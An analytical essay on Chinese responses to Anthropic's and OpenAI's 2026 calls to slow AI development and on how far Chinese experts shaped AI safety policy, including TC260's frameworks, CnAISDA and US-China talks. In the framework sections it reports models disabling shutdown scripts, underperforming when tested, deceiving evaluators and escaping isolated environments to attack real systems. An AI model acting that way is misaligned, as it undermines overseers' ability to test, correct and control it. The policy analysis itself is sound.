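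Yet the editorial did not deny that AI could escape control, and argued that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control". The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was milder, saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper global governance. His remarks, as reported by Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, don't dismiss the underlying risks either. The cyberspace regulator's frameworks had included a loss-of-control scenario since 2024, as The Straits Times pointed out that week. This made it hard for officials to call the danger imaginary, and easier to question Amodei's motives.

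In the Global Times article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance said that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to protect his company from cheap and increasingly capable Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics specialist in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that companies gain influence and higher valuations by making AI look mysterious and dangerous, but also that people should take the long-term risks seriously. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, thought it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over it.

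Xiang's objection is the best of these. Amodei's two aims are compatible, because a country with a larger lead can slow down with less fear of losing it, but that reasoning only appeals to the country in front. Xiao may be right about commercial motives, but we can't tell from those motives whether the warning is right.

Four of the six Chinese experts quoted in the two *Global Times* articles specialise in telecoms or trade, and a state newspaper was unlikely to look for someone who agreed with Amodei. The articles are therefore a poor guide to what AI scientists thought. Suspicion of Amodei's motives is also not especially Chinese, since the first article quoted the BBC, *The Atlantic* and an American investor on the same theme.

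Ma Jihua, another telecoms specialist, told Qi that no company would actually slow down, and that each wanted its rivals to do so while it kept going. By November, both Anthropic and OpenAI said they had slowed their internal development.

Among companies, Eric Xu of Huawei gave the best-known answer, that China might need to speed up. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, gave a more revealing one in a personal blog post that he published on 13 September and that went viral. Irene Zhang (2026) translated much of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes a model run fast on a chip, and expects AI to match him at it within six months to a year. He thinks AI could lead either to shared abundance or to a few companies keeping the best systems for themselves. He keeps working because other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped.

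Liu Shengyu then wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang rightly calls the comparison abhorrent, but Liu's underlying argument closely resembles Amodei's. Both men believe that very powerful AI is coming soon, that stopping alone would achieve little, and that the worst outcome is for the wrong people to control it. Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead, while Liu wants to give the best models to everyone. Neither remedy does much about a model that nobody can control, and open release could make that problem worse.

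Several prominent Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked him to remove it. Zhang describes the comments on Zhihu, RedNote and the blog itself as overwhelmingly supportive. Some commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others said Amodei's talk of major risks was tired alarmism.

Zhang thinks many Chinese readers can't believe that Amodei means what he says. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul that summer, she told a Chinese attendee who had long worked around AI that Amodei supports export controls because he believes democracies should dominate a technology this powerful. The attendee found this almost too simple to be true. Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing look for a coordinated plot against China, while technologists feel betrayed by American colleagues whose ideals they thought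 they shared. Her account of the anger is plausible, but it relies on conversations and online comments, and people who comment on a viral attack on Anthropic are probably angrier than most Chinese engineers.

Chinese writers have also read Amodei more charitably. Earlier in 2026, ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* translated a commentator who said that Amodei's main concern was highly capable AI itself rather than any particular country. The commentator still thought that Anthropic had joined America's campaign against Chinese technology. That reading fits the September essay better than calling it a "Cold War playbook" or a pure appeal for safety.

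### Replies to the November essays

In November, Amodei published a sequel, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also wrote an essay. Amodei proposed five principles for AI laws, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Altman said that his company had lost real competitive ground by slowing down. Senior mainland experts replied at HKUST's forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. The details come from a South China Morning Post report summarised in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026).

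Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount" and opposed holding back the whole field over any single worry. But he accepted restrictions on systems that might exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such systems are among those that most worry Western safety researchers.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Relying on market forces seems odd for someone worried about vested interests. He also compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and called for a law requiring companies to report incidents. The comparison supports more regulation than he may have intended, because aviation authorities approve a new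 type of aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground it after a crash. Neither China nor the United States has a comparable system for the danger of losing control of a model.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits set for it. This is a serious problem for Gao's proposal, because regulators can't restrict only the dangerous systems if nobody can identify them in time. Xue's remark is also a reason not to treat the panel as a united Chinese refusal. According to Zeng Yi, Xue had backed the 2025 call to ban the development of superintelligence, a much stronger demand than Amodei's.

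Xinhua, the state news agency, did not mention the argument over slowing down in its report on the forum.

### Self-improvement under other names

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would require a way to recognise it. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that foreigners often fail to recognise it in China because researchers there use different words for it.

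At American companies, the phrase usually means a software loop in which AI writes code and runs experiments that produce a better model, which then does the same work faster. Many Chinese scientists describe a loop that includes the physical world. A model takes in images and sound as well as text, predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action, acts through a robot, and improves by training on the result. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI has described this sequence, and Qian finds parts of it in the ideas of Alibaba's Eddie Wu, Andrew Yao, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. This loop would be much slower, because a robot can't perform experiments as fast as a computer can run code.

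Qian suggests that China's circumstances encouraged this vision. The country is short of advanced chips but has many factories and robots, so its researchers have reason to favour a route that depends less on chips. She makes the same point about Americans, who have plenty of chips and expect software to be decisive.

Chinese laboratories have also worked on the software loop, often without calling it recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that records how agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute called it a "self-evolving closed loop" and said it had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian doesn't think either was hiding anything. Automated programming is useful whatever a company believes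 about AGI, and state-funded scientists have good reason to describe their work in terms that match the government's plans for spreading AI through the economy.

She is right that how often Chinese speakers say "recursive self-improvement" is a bad measure of how much of it they do. Her examples are less conclusive about how far they had got. A hundred new designs may include few useful ones, and a model can write most of a company's code while people still choose what to build. But American companies cite similar figures as signs of progress towards self-improvement, so analysts should judge both countries by the same standard.

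The difference in wording has since narrowed. By September, Tang Jie of Zhipu AI was using the English abbreviation "RSI" for his company's work. Qian's warning still matters for anyone drafting an agreement. A limit that applied only to projects called recursive self-improvement would not cover a laboratory that called the same work "agentic capability". The agreement would have to describe the activity, for example by stating how much research AI may do on a new model without human approval.

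### Whose definition of risk?

Well before Amodei's essay, the Tsinghua scholar Dong (2025) offered a broader explanation for why warnings like his cause arguments. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong asked why countries that agree AI could threaten human survival go straight back to competing, and answered that defining the risk had become part of the competition. In Dong's view, talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley and presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe prefers to talk about ethics and trustworthy AI, which suits its experience of regulating data.

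Dong also applied the argument to China, describing China's phrase "AI safety is a global public good" as a challenge to Western dominance. This makes the essay more persuasive than the Global Times editorial, which presents only the American side as strategic. The essay also explains well why companies tend to emphasise the dangers that their own methods address, and why governments prefer definitions that give them a say in decisions.

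But Dong goes too far in saying that people construct the story first and deduce the technical threat afterwards. DeepSeek's engineers didn't need an American theory to notice that an agent had damaged their storage system, and Zeng and Yao have warned about extinction with no obvious interest in making American companies more important. Dong recommends letting countries try different forms of governance and learn from the results. That works for harms that stay within a country, such as a biased hiring system, but works badly for a model that copies itself across borders, since one country's failed experiment could affect everyone.

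In July 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project had made an opposite charge, arguing that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are themselves unsafe by the standards of freer societies. To show what official safety rules produce, he asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu AI's and DeepSeek's models gave stock answers praising the government's policies and named no programmes. Alibaba's named some, and also recommended government-sponsored activities. When he asked about Taiwan's democratisation process, Zhipu AI's model answered that there was no such thing.

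Colville argues more broadly that using AI to control what people can know is one of the catastrophic risks Western researchers discuss, which is fair. A government that used AI to make its rule permanent could deprive people of power over their future without any machine escaping control. But Colville's tests, a few questions to three chatbots, show only that the companies comply with censorship. They don't show whether the companies also work on preventing loss of control.

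Dong and Colville could both be right. American companies can benefit from talk of extinction, and Beijing can benefit from calling censorship safety. These motives are reasons to check the claims, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous the technology is.

### Which disagreements are real

Some of the differences would remain even if everyone used the same words and could speak freely. The clearest is over who would bear the burden of a slowdown. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind and both countries halve their pace. Chinese developers would then need a year to reach today's American level, so an apparently equal slowdown would double their delay. If only the Americans slowed down, China would catch up. Amodei's September plan combined a voluntary American slowdown with measures to hold China back further, which made the plan easier for Americans to accept and much harder for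 the Chinese.

Unlike a slowdown, a limit on how dangerous AI systems may be would let the country that is behind catch up with the leader before having to stop. This may help explain why Yao, Xue and other Chinese scientists have signed calls for red lines, and even for a ban on superintelligence, while others in China reject a slower pace. Fairness is unlikely to be the only reason, since the signatories also tend to be more worried than the critics. But American negotiators would probably find it easier to discuss a limit on danger with China than a slowdown.

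Chinese resistance to a slowdown also reflects doubts that it could work. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* translates a Chinese engineer's reply to Amodei's earlier essay on DeepSeek. The engineer argued that export controls might change the pace of competition but couldn't stop the world from developing more advanced AI. That may be true over decades, but someone who expects a dangerous system within three years would still value a delay of a few months.

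Timelines matter for the same reason, but views on them don't differ consistently by country. Putting development first, as Gao does, makes more sense if dangerous systems are decades away, and the embodied route to AGI that Qian describes would be slow. But Liu Shengyu expects AI to match his own expert work within a year, and surveys have found that researchers who studied in China or elsewhere in Asia forecast earlier dates than those who studied in America.

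Many apparent disagreements are partly about wording. *Anquan* can mean safety or security, "consciousness" may refer to a machine having its own goals, and work on self-improvement may go by another name. A translator can clear up much of the confusion by asking what a system would do.

Trust in the state is the hardest difference to judge. Amodei can write that an authoritarian government might use AI to entrench its power, and American critics can say the same about their own government or about him. Public discussion in China mostly treats the state as what will keep companies and machines under control. Some Chinese experts surely believe this, and they may regard American companies as a greater danger than their own government. Those who don't believe it have almost nowhere to say so. Even Liu Shengyu, who could compare Anthropic to Hitler without losing his post, cut short his description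 of a future of communist abundance because he worried that censors would block it.

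## How far expert views have shaped policy

Chinese officials now use some of the language that scientists used in their warnings. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told WAIC that AI should "always remain under human control", and that September TC260 wrote that AI was already showing signs of improving itself. The scientists may have persuaded the government, but officials could also have taken the same ideas from foreign governments, accidents or their own engineers, and scientists sometimes repeat what officials have already said.

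### From experts to rules

The best-known account of how China makes its AI regulations is a 2023 paper by Matt Sheehan, the China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment. He compared the process to a funnel. Events in society and the Party's ideology set the general direction. Academics, think-tank staff, journalists and company researchers then debate the problem, often drawing on foreign work, and develop proposals that officials can use. Ministries choose among the proposals, bargain with one another and write the rules. Researchers at Tencent, for example, promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral name for deepfake technology, and the CAC put that term in the title of its 2022 rules. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 ChinaTalk discussion, Sheehan again described groups in China that promote issues, some of which gain support among leaders.

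Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that academics are often the main channel for policy ideas in China and frequently advise senior Party leaders. But they add that university presidents are usually Party officials, so research priorities also tend to follow national ones.

A claim that experts influenced a policy is convincing if they made their argument before the policy was written, helped to write it, and used distinctive wording that reappears in it, and if nothing else explains the policy better. The wording has to be distinctive because phrases such as "safe and controllable" are common throughout Chinese AI policy. Ruling out better explanations is the hardest part, since a policy usually has several causes and officials seldom explain which one mattered.

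Engineers at the national emergency response centre or CAICT shape AI rules because drafting them is part of their job. A more interesting question is whether scientists such as Yao, Zeng and Xue, who warned about catastrophe in international statements, have also changed what the government does.

### Loss of control in three frameworks

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) states that its purpose is to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. The Straits Times reported that the document also said nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources on its own, replicated itself, became self-aware, sought power and competed with humans for control.

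The 2025 drafters added that AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence before it began to seek power, and they adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the drafters also wanted people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, considered the attention to existential risk one of the most important changes. Another explainer on the CAC's website referred to threats to human survival and to "AI breaking loose".

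TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now treats some of the danger as present. Its preface says AI already shows a trend of accelerating itself through recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether people will still be able to foresee and control its development. The drafters list deceiving evaluators, hiding real abilities and refusing users' instructions among ordinary model faults. They cite industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of an isolated environment and attacked real systems.

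This is an improvement on 2024 because an engineer can check whether a model interferes with its own shutdown, whereas "self-awareness" is almost impossible to test. The scientists' Shanghai statement of July 2025 had made a similar change.

The drafters have mixed priorities, though. One paragraph of the 2026 framework calls for research on shared rules for catastrophic AI risks and describes promoting innovation as the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*). The supply-chain risks include foreign export controls, which have little to do with rogue AI.

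Experts took part in the drafting. The emergency response centre, CNCERT, organised the 2025 version, and the acknowledgements list leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. For the 2026 version, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a data and technology centre of the CAC, and unnamed research institutes and companies. Zhou Bowen was chairing TC260's working group on AI safety by then, so he probably had some influence, but the announcement mentions neither him nor his group.

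The similar wording suggests that the Beijing statement influenced TC260's first framework, but doesn't prove it. Six months before the framework, the signatories in Beijing had drawn red lines against AI that copies itself or seeks power, and both ideas appear in TC260's scenario. But the committee already knew about self-replication, because its standard for generative AI, finalized shortly before the Beijing meeting, covered models that copy themselves. Both groups probably drew on the international discussion that followed GPT-4's release, and Chinese scientists had helped bring that discussion to China.

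### How CnAISDA began, and what it can do

The creation of CnAISDA is the clearest case of experts getting something they wanted. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. When Max Tegmark brought up the subject on a panel at BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese participants were enthusiastic about the idea of a Chinese institute.

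Singer and colleagues describe the months of manoeuvring that followed, when groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations about a similar network for development and safety research. The official body appeared in February 2025, at a Paris event hosted by Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute, which Yao heads. The official body's telephone number and address are at Tsinghua. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, wrote that the body had government support.

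The language matches as well as the people. In Paris, CnAISDA presented a document that included a call for early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", which is much closer to the wording of the scientists' joint statements than to that of the chatbot rules.

Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. This doesn't count against the experts' influence, because outside advisers often succeed as they did, by offering officials something that serves the government's own aims. But the motive suggests that the government was less interested in giving the new body any power at home.

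CnAISDA can speak for China abroad, advise the government and bring together existing institutions. Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that it tested models itself or had its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Several of CnAISDA's members test models, but they did so before it existed, and joining gave none of them authority over a company. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its English name puts safety before development, the reverse of the order in its Chinese name.

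In September 2025 Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would replace CnAISDA as the country's main body for international engagement. That has not fully happened, since CnAISDA was still holding meetings in July 2026. But the 2026 framework names the new organisation as an example of an authoritative platform for international cooperation.

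### The plenum, the working group and the rules on agents

In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social goals for about five years, called for "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Singer and colleagues call this the Party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety until then. AI safety appeared alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, which suggests that the leaders were thinking of serious public dangers.

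The timing is consistent with the scientists' campaign having influenced the decision, since Yao, Zeng and others had issued a warning in Beijing about existential risks four months earlier. The wording is much weaker evidence of their influence. "Safety supervision" could mean checking chatbots for forbidden content, and the official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official in Jiangsu province later wrote in the *People's Daily* that the goal required research on "frontier safety technology". The article shows that an official could read the sentence as covering frontier risks, but not that its drafters intended this or that a scientist suggested it.

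Zhou's working group connects a laboratory to rule-making more directly. TC260 announced the group, which is dedicated to AI safety, on 20 March 2026. It had previously handled AI safety in a group that also covered other new technologies, such as quantum computing. Concordia AI reported that at the new group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results.

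On 4 April TC260 published its priorities for the year, which covered agents, guardrails, data protection, services that imitate people, grading the security risks of AI applications, and assessing organisations' security capabilities. The work on agents and guardrails could help keep AI under control, but loss of control was not a separate priority. Zhou has to work with deputies whose institutions mostly deal with other problems. Standards are also easier to write for dangers that engineers can already measure. A better sign of his influence would be a revised plan for future standards that included tests for deception or resistance to shutdown.

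The official warnings about OpenClaw explain the timing of the May 2026 guidelines on agents better than any scientist's speech does. The last warning came two months before the guidelines.

Specialists still supplied much of the content. The AI Industry Alliance had worked on agent safety before OpenClaw became popular, and by April standards bodies were drafting a national standard on agent security and an industry standard for the protocol that connects models to tools. When officials suddenly needed rules, they could therefore draw on existing expertise and drafts, much as Sheehan's account would predict. The phrase "operational loss of control" in the guidelines is weak evidence of influence from the scientists who fear extinction, because engineers also use the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, for ordinary failures.

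### The AI law that scholars keep drafting

Two groups of legal scholars have been especially active in proposing a national AI law. One, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), is preparing the fourth version of its "AI Model Law". The other, centred on the China University of Political Science and Law, published its own draft in 2024. Both groups emphasised extreme risks in spring 2026. The CASS group would require developers to monitor and assess models to prevent catastrophes from "technical loss of control" or cascading failures, and would extend this duty to agents. The other group wrote that AI's risks are shifting from local and controllable to "systemic and extreme".

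None of the scholars' proposals for an AI law has been enacted. China's cabinet put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off the plan for 2025. A revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI in late 2025, according to AI Safety in China, but that falls far short of what the scholars want. On 3 November 2026, officials said at a press conference held by the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning body, that China would speed up work on comprehensive AI legislation. Caixin noted that the country still had no unified national AI law.

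So far, the drafts are better evidence of what scholars think than of what the state intends. They could matter a great deal if officials now start drafting seriously, because officials would have detailed texts to borrow from. The overlap between the two groups also makes a shared proposal more likely.

Scholars also seem to have borrowed some of their language from officials. In April 2025 the Politburo called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" for AI. A year later the CASS scholars asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the 2026 framework lists almost the same sequence in its principle on preventing loss of control. Legal scholars who want officials to adopt a proposal have a reason to phrase it in the leadership's words. Someone who compared only the CASS proposal and the framework might wrongly conclude that TC260 had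 copied the scholars.

### What Xi has said

Xi attended WAIC for the first time in July 2026. Experts had already used two of the phrases in his speech there.

In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms that asked people to ensure that AI is always under human control. Xi asked for the same thing five years later, and the 2026 framework repeats it. The people, wording and timing are consistent with the committee having influenced policy, but the phrase is so general that it could have come from almost any source. It also doesn't specify who should have control. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for a Washington think tank, Lee (2026) asks "whose control?", because the Party might also consider losing command of information a dangerous loss of control.

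Xi's reference to "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks is more distinctive. The 2025 framework sorts AI risks into intrinsic, application and derivative ones. Xi used the first and last of these terms ten months later, so his speechwriters very likely took them from TC260's specialists or from CAC officials who worked with them. Specialists were already using the word *yansheng* ("derivative") before Xi's speech, which also helps explain why the engineer Fang Binxing used it in his November talk. Xi's use of the terms doesn't show that he shares the scientists' fears, because derivative risks include lost jobs and damage to education as well as AI escaping control.

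Only a few experts speak to the leadership in person. The Politburo, which comprises the country's most powerful officials, has held two study sessions on AI. Gao Wen lectured at the first in 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at the second in 2025. Neither is among the scientists best known for warning about extinction, and Gao puts development first. If experts do influence the Politburo, they may not be the ones most worried about AI. Even so, the official account of the 2025 session mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges".

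### The talks between Xi and Trump

The official US-China dialogue that began in Geneva in May 2024 produced modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The paper describes the main advance as the agreement between Presidents Xi and Biden that November to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

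When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, most of the news about AI came from remarks to journalists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. ORF Middle East quotes Trump as saying there had been discussion of "possibly working together for guardrails". The official accounts of the meeting covered AI only briefly, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out.

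The September meeting in Washington had more definite results. A White House fact sheet announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next meeting was due by November. The fact sheet is the US government's account of what both sides agreed to, and it contained no promise by either to slow down. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that, in public, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

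Their November meeting in Shenzhen produced less in writing. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this second agreement.

Chinese experts had asked for something like the incident channel in the Venice statement of 2024 and in the recommendations Xue's institute published in May 2026. In February 2026, Concordia AI, two Tsinghua centres and several Western institutions held a workshop on crises caused by advanced AI, alongside the Munich Security Conference. People who attend such meetings often brief officials afterwards, so the idea could easily have reached both governments through such briefings.

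But governments have used hotlines to manage dangerous technology since the Cold War, and the announcement of Mythos in April 2026 gave them a more immediate reason to want one. Even some Chinese experts who favoured talks cited Mythos. In an article summarised by Concordia AI, they used it to argue that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective governance of AI.

Chinese experts weren't united behind the talks, either. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported that most were more interested in chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright. Some asked why the United States presented itself as the leader on AI safety when it had no basic federal law on AI. A communication channel is also a modest result. An analyst writing for the Asia Society worried that the leaders' endorsement might yield "a channel rather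 than a process", because officials on both sides still had the difficult work of deciding what to discuss and how to check it.

### The case against expert influence

Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, observed in September 2025 that academics were still debating AI governance intensely while the government had become much more cautious, and that many of these debates seemed to have little effect on policy. The CAC had not followed its rules on generative AI with a rush of binding laws, and instead kept its influence through TC260's yearly frameworks.

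Those frameworks are not legally binding. A company can ignore their passages on loss of control without breaking the law, but it can lose permission to operate if its chatbot breaks the rules on political content. Sheehan and Singer take the frameworks seriously but agree that China's binding AI rules have mainly concerned political content and that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk. The government wants more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Lee argues that the people worried about frontier risk have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries, which want control of information and rapid adoption.

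New safety work often reflects those ministries' interests. That July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a state-led benchmark that addressed concerns including data leaks and models that invent facts.

Foreign models and incidents also explain much of what changed in 2026. Mythos put AI back on the diplomatic agenda, OpenClaw prompted the rules on agents, and reports of models that resisted shutdown or attacked outside systems gave TC260's drafters new examples. A sceptic could argue that Chinese officials were responding to news of these events rather than to the scientists, who happened to be warning about the same things.

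### How well the objections hold up

That explanation can't account for the first framework. TC260 published it nineteen months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and well before OpenClaw existed, yet it already described AI that replicates itself and seeks power. Someone had persuaded the drafters to take that scenario seriously when there was little practical experience of it. Foreign governments and researchers may have influenced them more than Chinese scientists did, but Zeng, Yao and Xue were among the main people carrying those ideas between the two groups.

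Experts can also influence policy by shaping how officials interpret incidents. A minister who hears that a model disabled its shutdown script may see a software fault, a problem for one American company or a warning about every advanced system. TC260's drafters treated it as a challenge to human control in general, the interpretation scientists had been offering for years. This is a weaker kind of influence than starting a policy, but it can determine what the policy covers.

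The frameworks have no legal force, but this matters less than it seems because China can turn guidance into standards quickly. TC260 published a draft list of the standards it would need four months after the first framework, and some standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. According to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that regulators may use the 2026 version as a benchmark even though it isn't mandatory.

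This reply is more convincing for AI safety in general than for loss of control. The standards that have progressed fastest cover labels, content and data. A paragraph about loss of control in a voluntary document places no burden on any ministry or company, so the experts may have got it included because nobody had a reason to object. We will learn more about their influence when a standard based on that paragraph would delay a profitable model.

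Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main audience for the frameworks is Chinese officials and developers, though some sceptics suspect that they are mainly diplomacy. TC260 publishes English versions, but it releases them at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations. A mainly domestic audience makes the text somewhat better evidence of what specialists in the system believe.

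### How experts reach governments elsewhere

Britain's AI safety institute hired researchers to test models and advise ministers, so outsiders can see which experts work for the government and read much of what the institute finds.

In the United States, company leaders have more direct access to government. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to punish the companies. Influence can also disappear quickly in Washington. Trump cancelled the previous administration's main order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, and the founding director of the American institute resigned soon afterwards. Security concerns later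 revived the subject. Tsinghua CISS noted that the same administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June 2026.

The European Union's AI Act gives experts a formal role by providing for a panel of independent scientists who can alert regulators to serious risks from general-purpose models. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, also led the drafting of a code of practice that covers loss of control and that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. Anyone can compare the code's successive drafts.

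Chinese experts may have as much access as their European counterparts, since some, such as Zhou, sit on the committees that write the standards. But China rarely publishes what each expert proposed or why officials accepted it. Chinese experts therefore appear less influential partly because outsiders can see less of their work.

### Grades

In the table, "well supported" means the people, wording and timing all fit expert influence, and no other explanation fits better. "Plausible" means some of the evidence fits, but something else could explain the result equally well. "Unsupported" means no public evidence connects the experts to the result, though they may still have played a part.

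| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists worried about catastrophe brought about CnAISDA | Well supported | They campaigned for it, launched it and lent it their institutions |
| Technical specialists put loss of control into the three frameworks | Well supported | Research institutes and companies helped to draft them |
| The scientists behind the international warnings caused that wording | Plausible | The ideas match, but TC260 had used some of them earlier |
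| Those scientists' warnings led to the July 2024 plenum decision | Unsupported | The official explanation listed other risks |
| Zhou has steered TC260's standards towards frontier risks | Plausible | He chairs the group and asked for this, but its first priorities were mostly practical |
| Security engineers shaped the May 2026 rules on agents | Well supported | They issued the warnings and were already working on standards |
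| Scientists who fear extinction shaped the rules on agents | Unsupported | OpenClaw explains the timing, and the wording is ordinary |
| Scholars' drafts have put extreme risks into an AI law | Unsupported | No national AI law exists |
| Specialists supplied Xi's vocabulary for AI risks | Plausible | His terms match the 2025 framework, but nobody has said who wrote the speech |
| Experts' proposals led to the US-China incident channel | Plausible | They had asked for something similar, but Mythos gave both governments a reason of their own |
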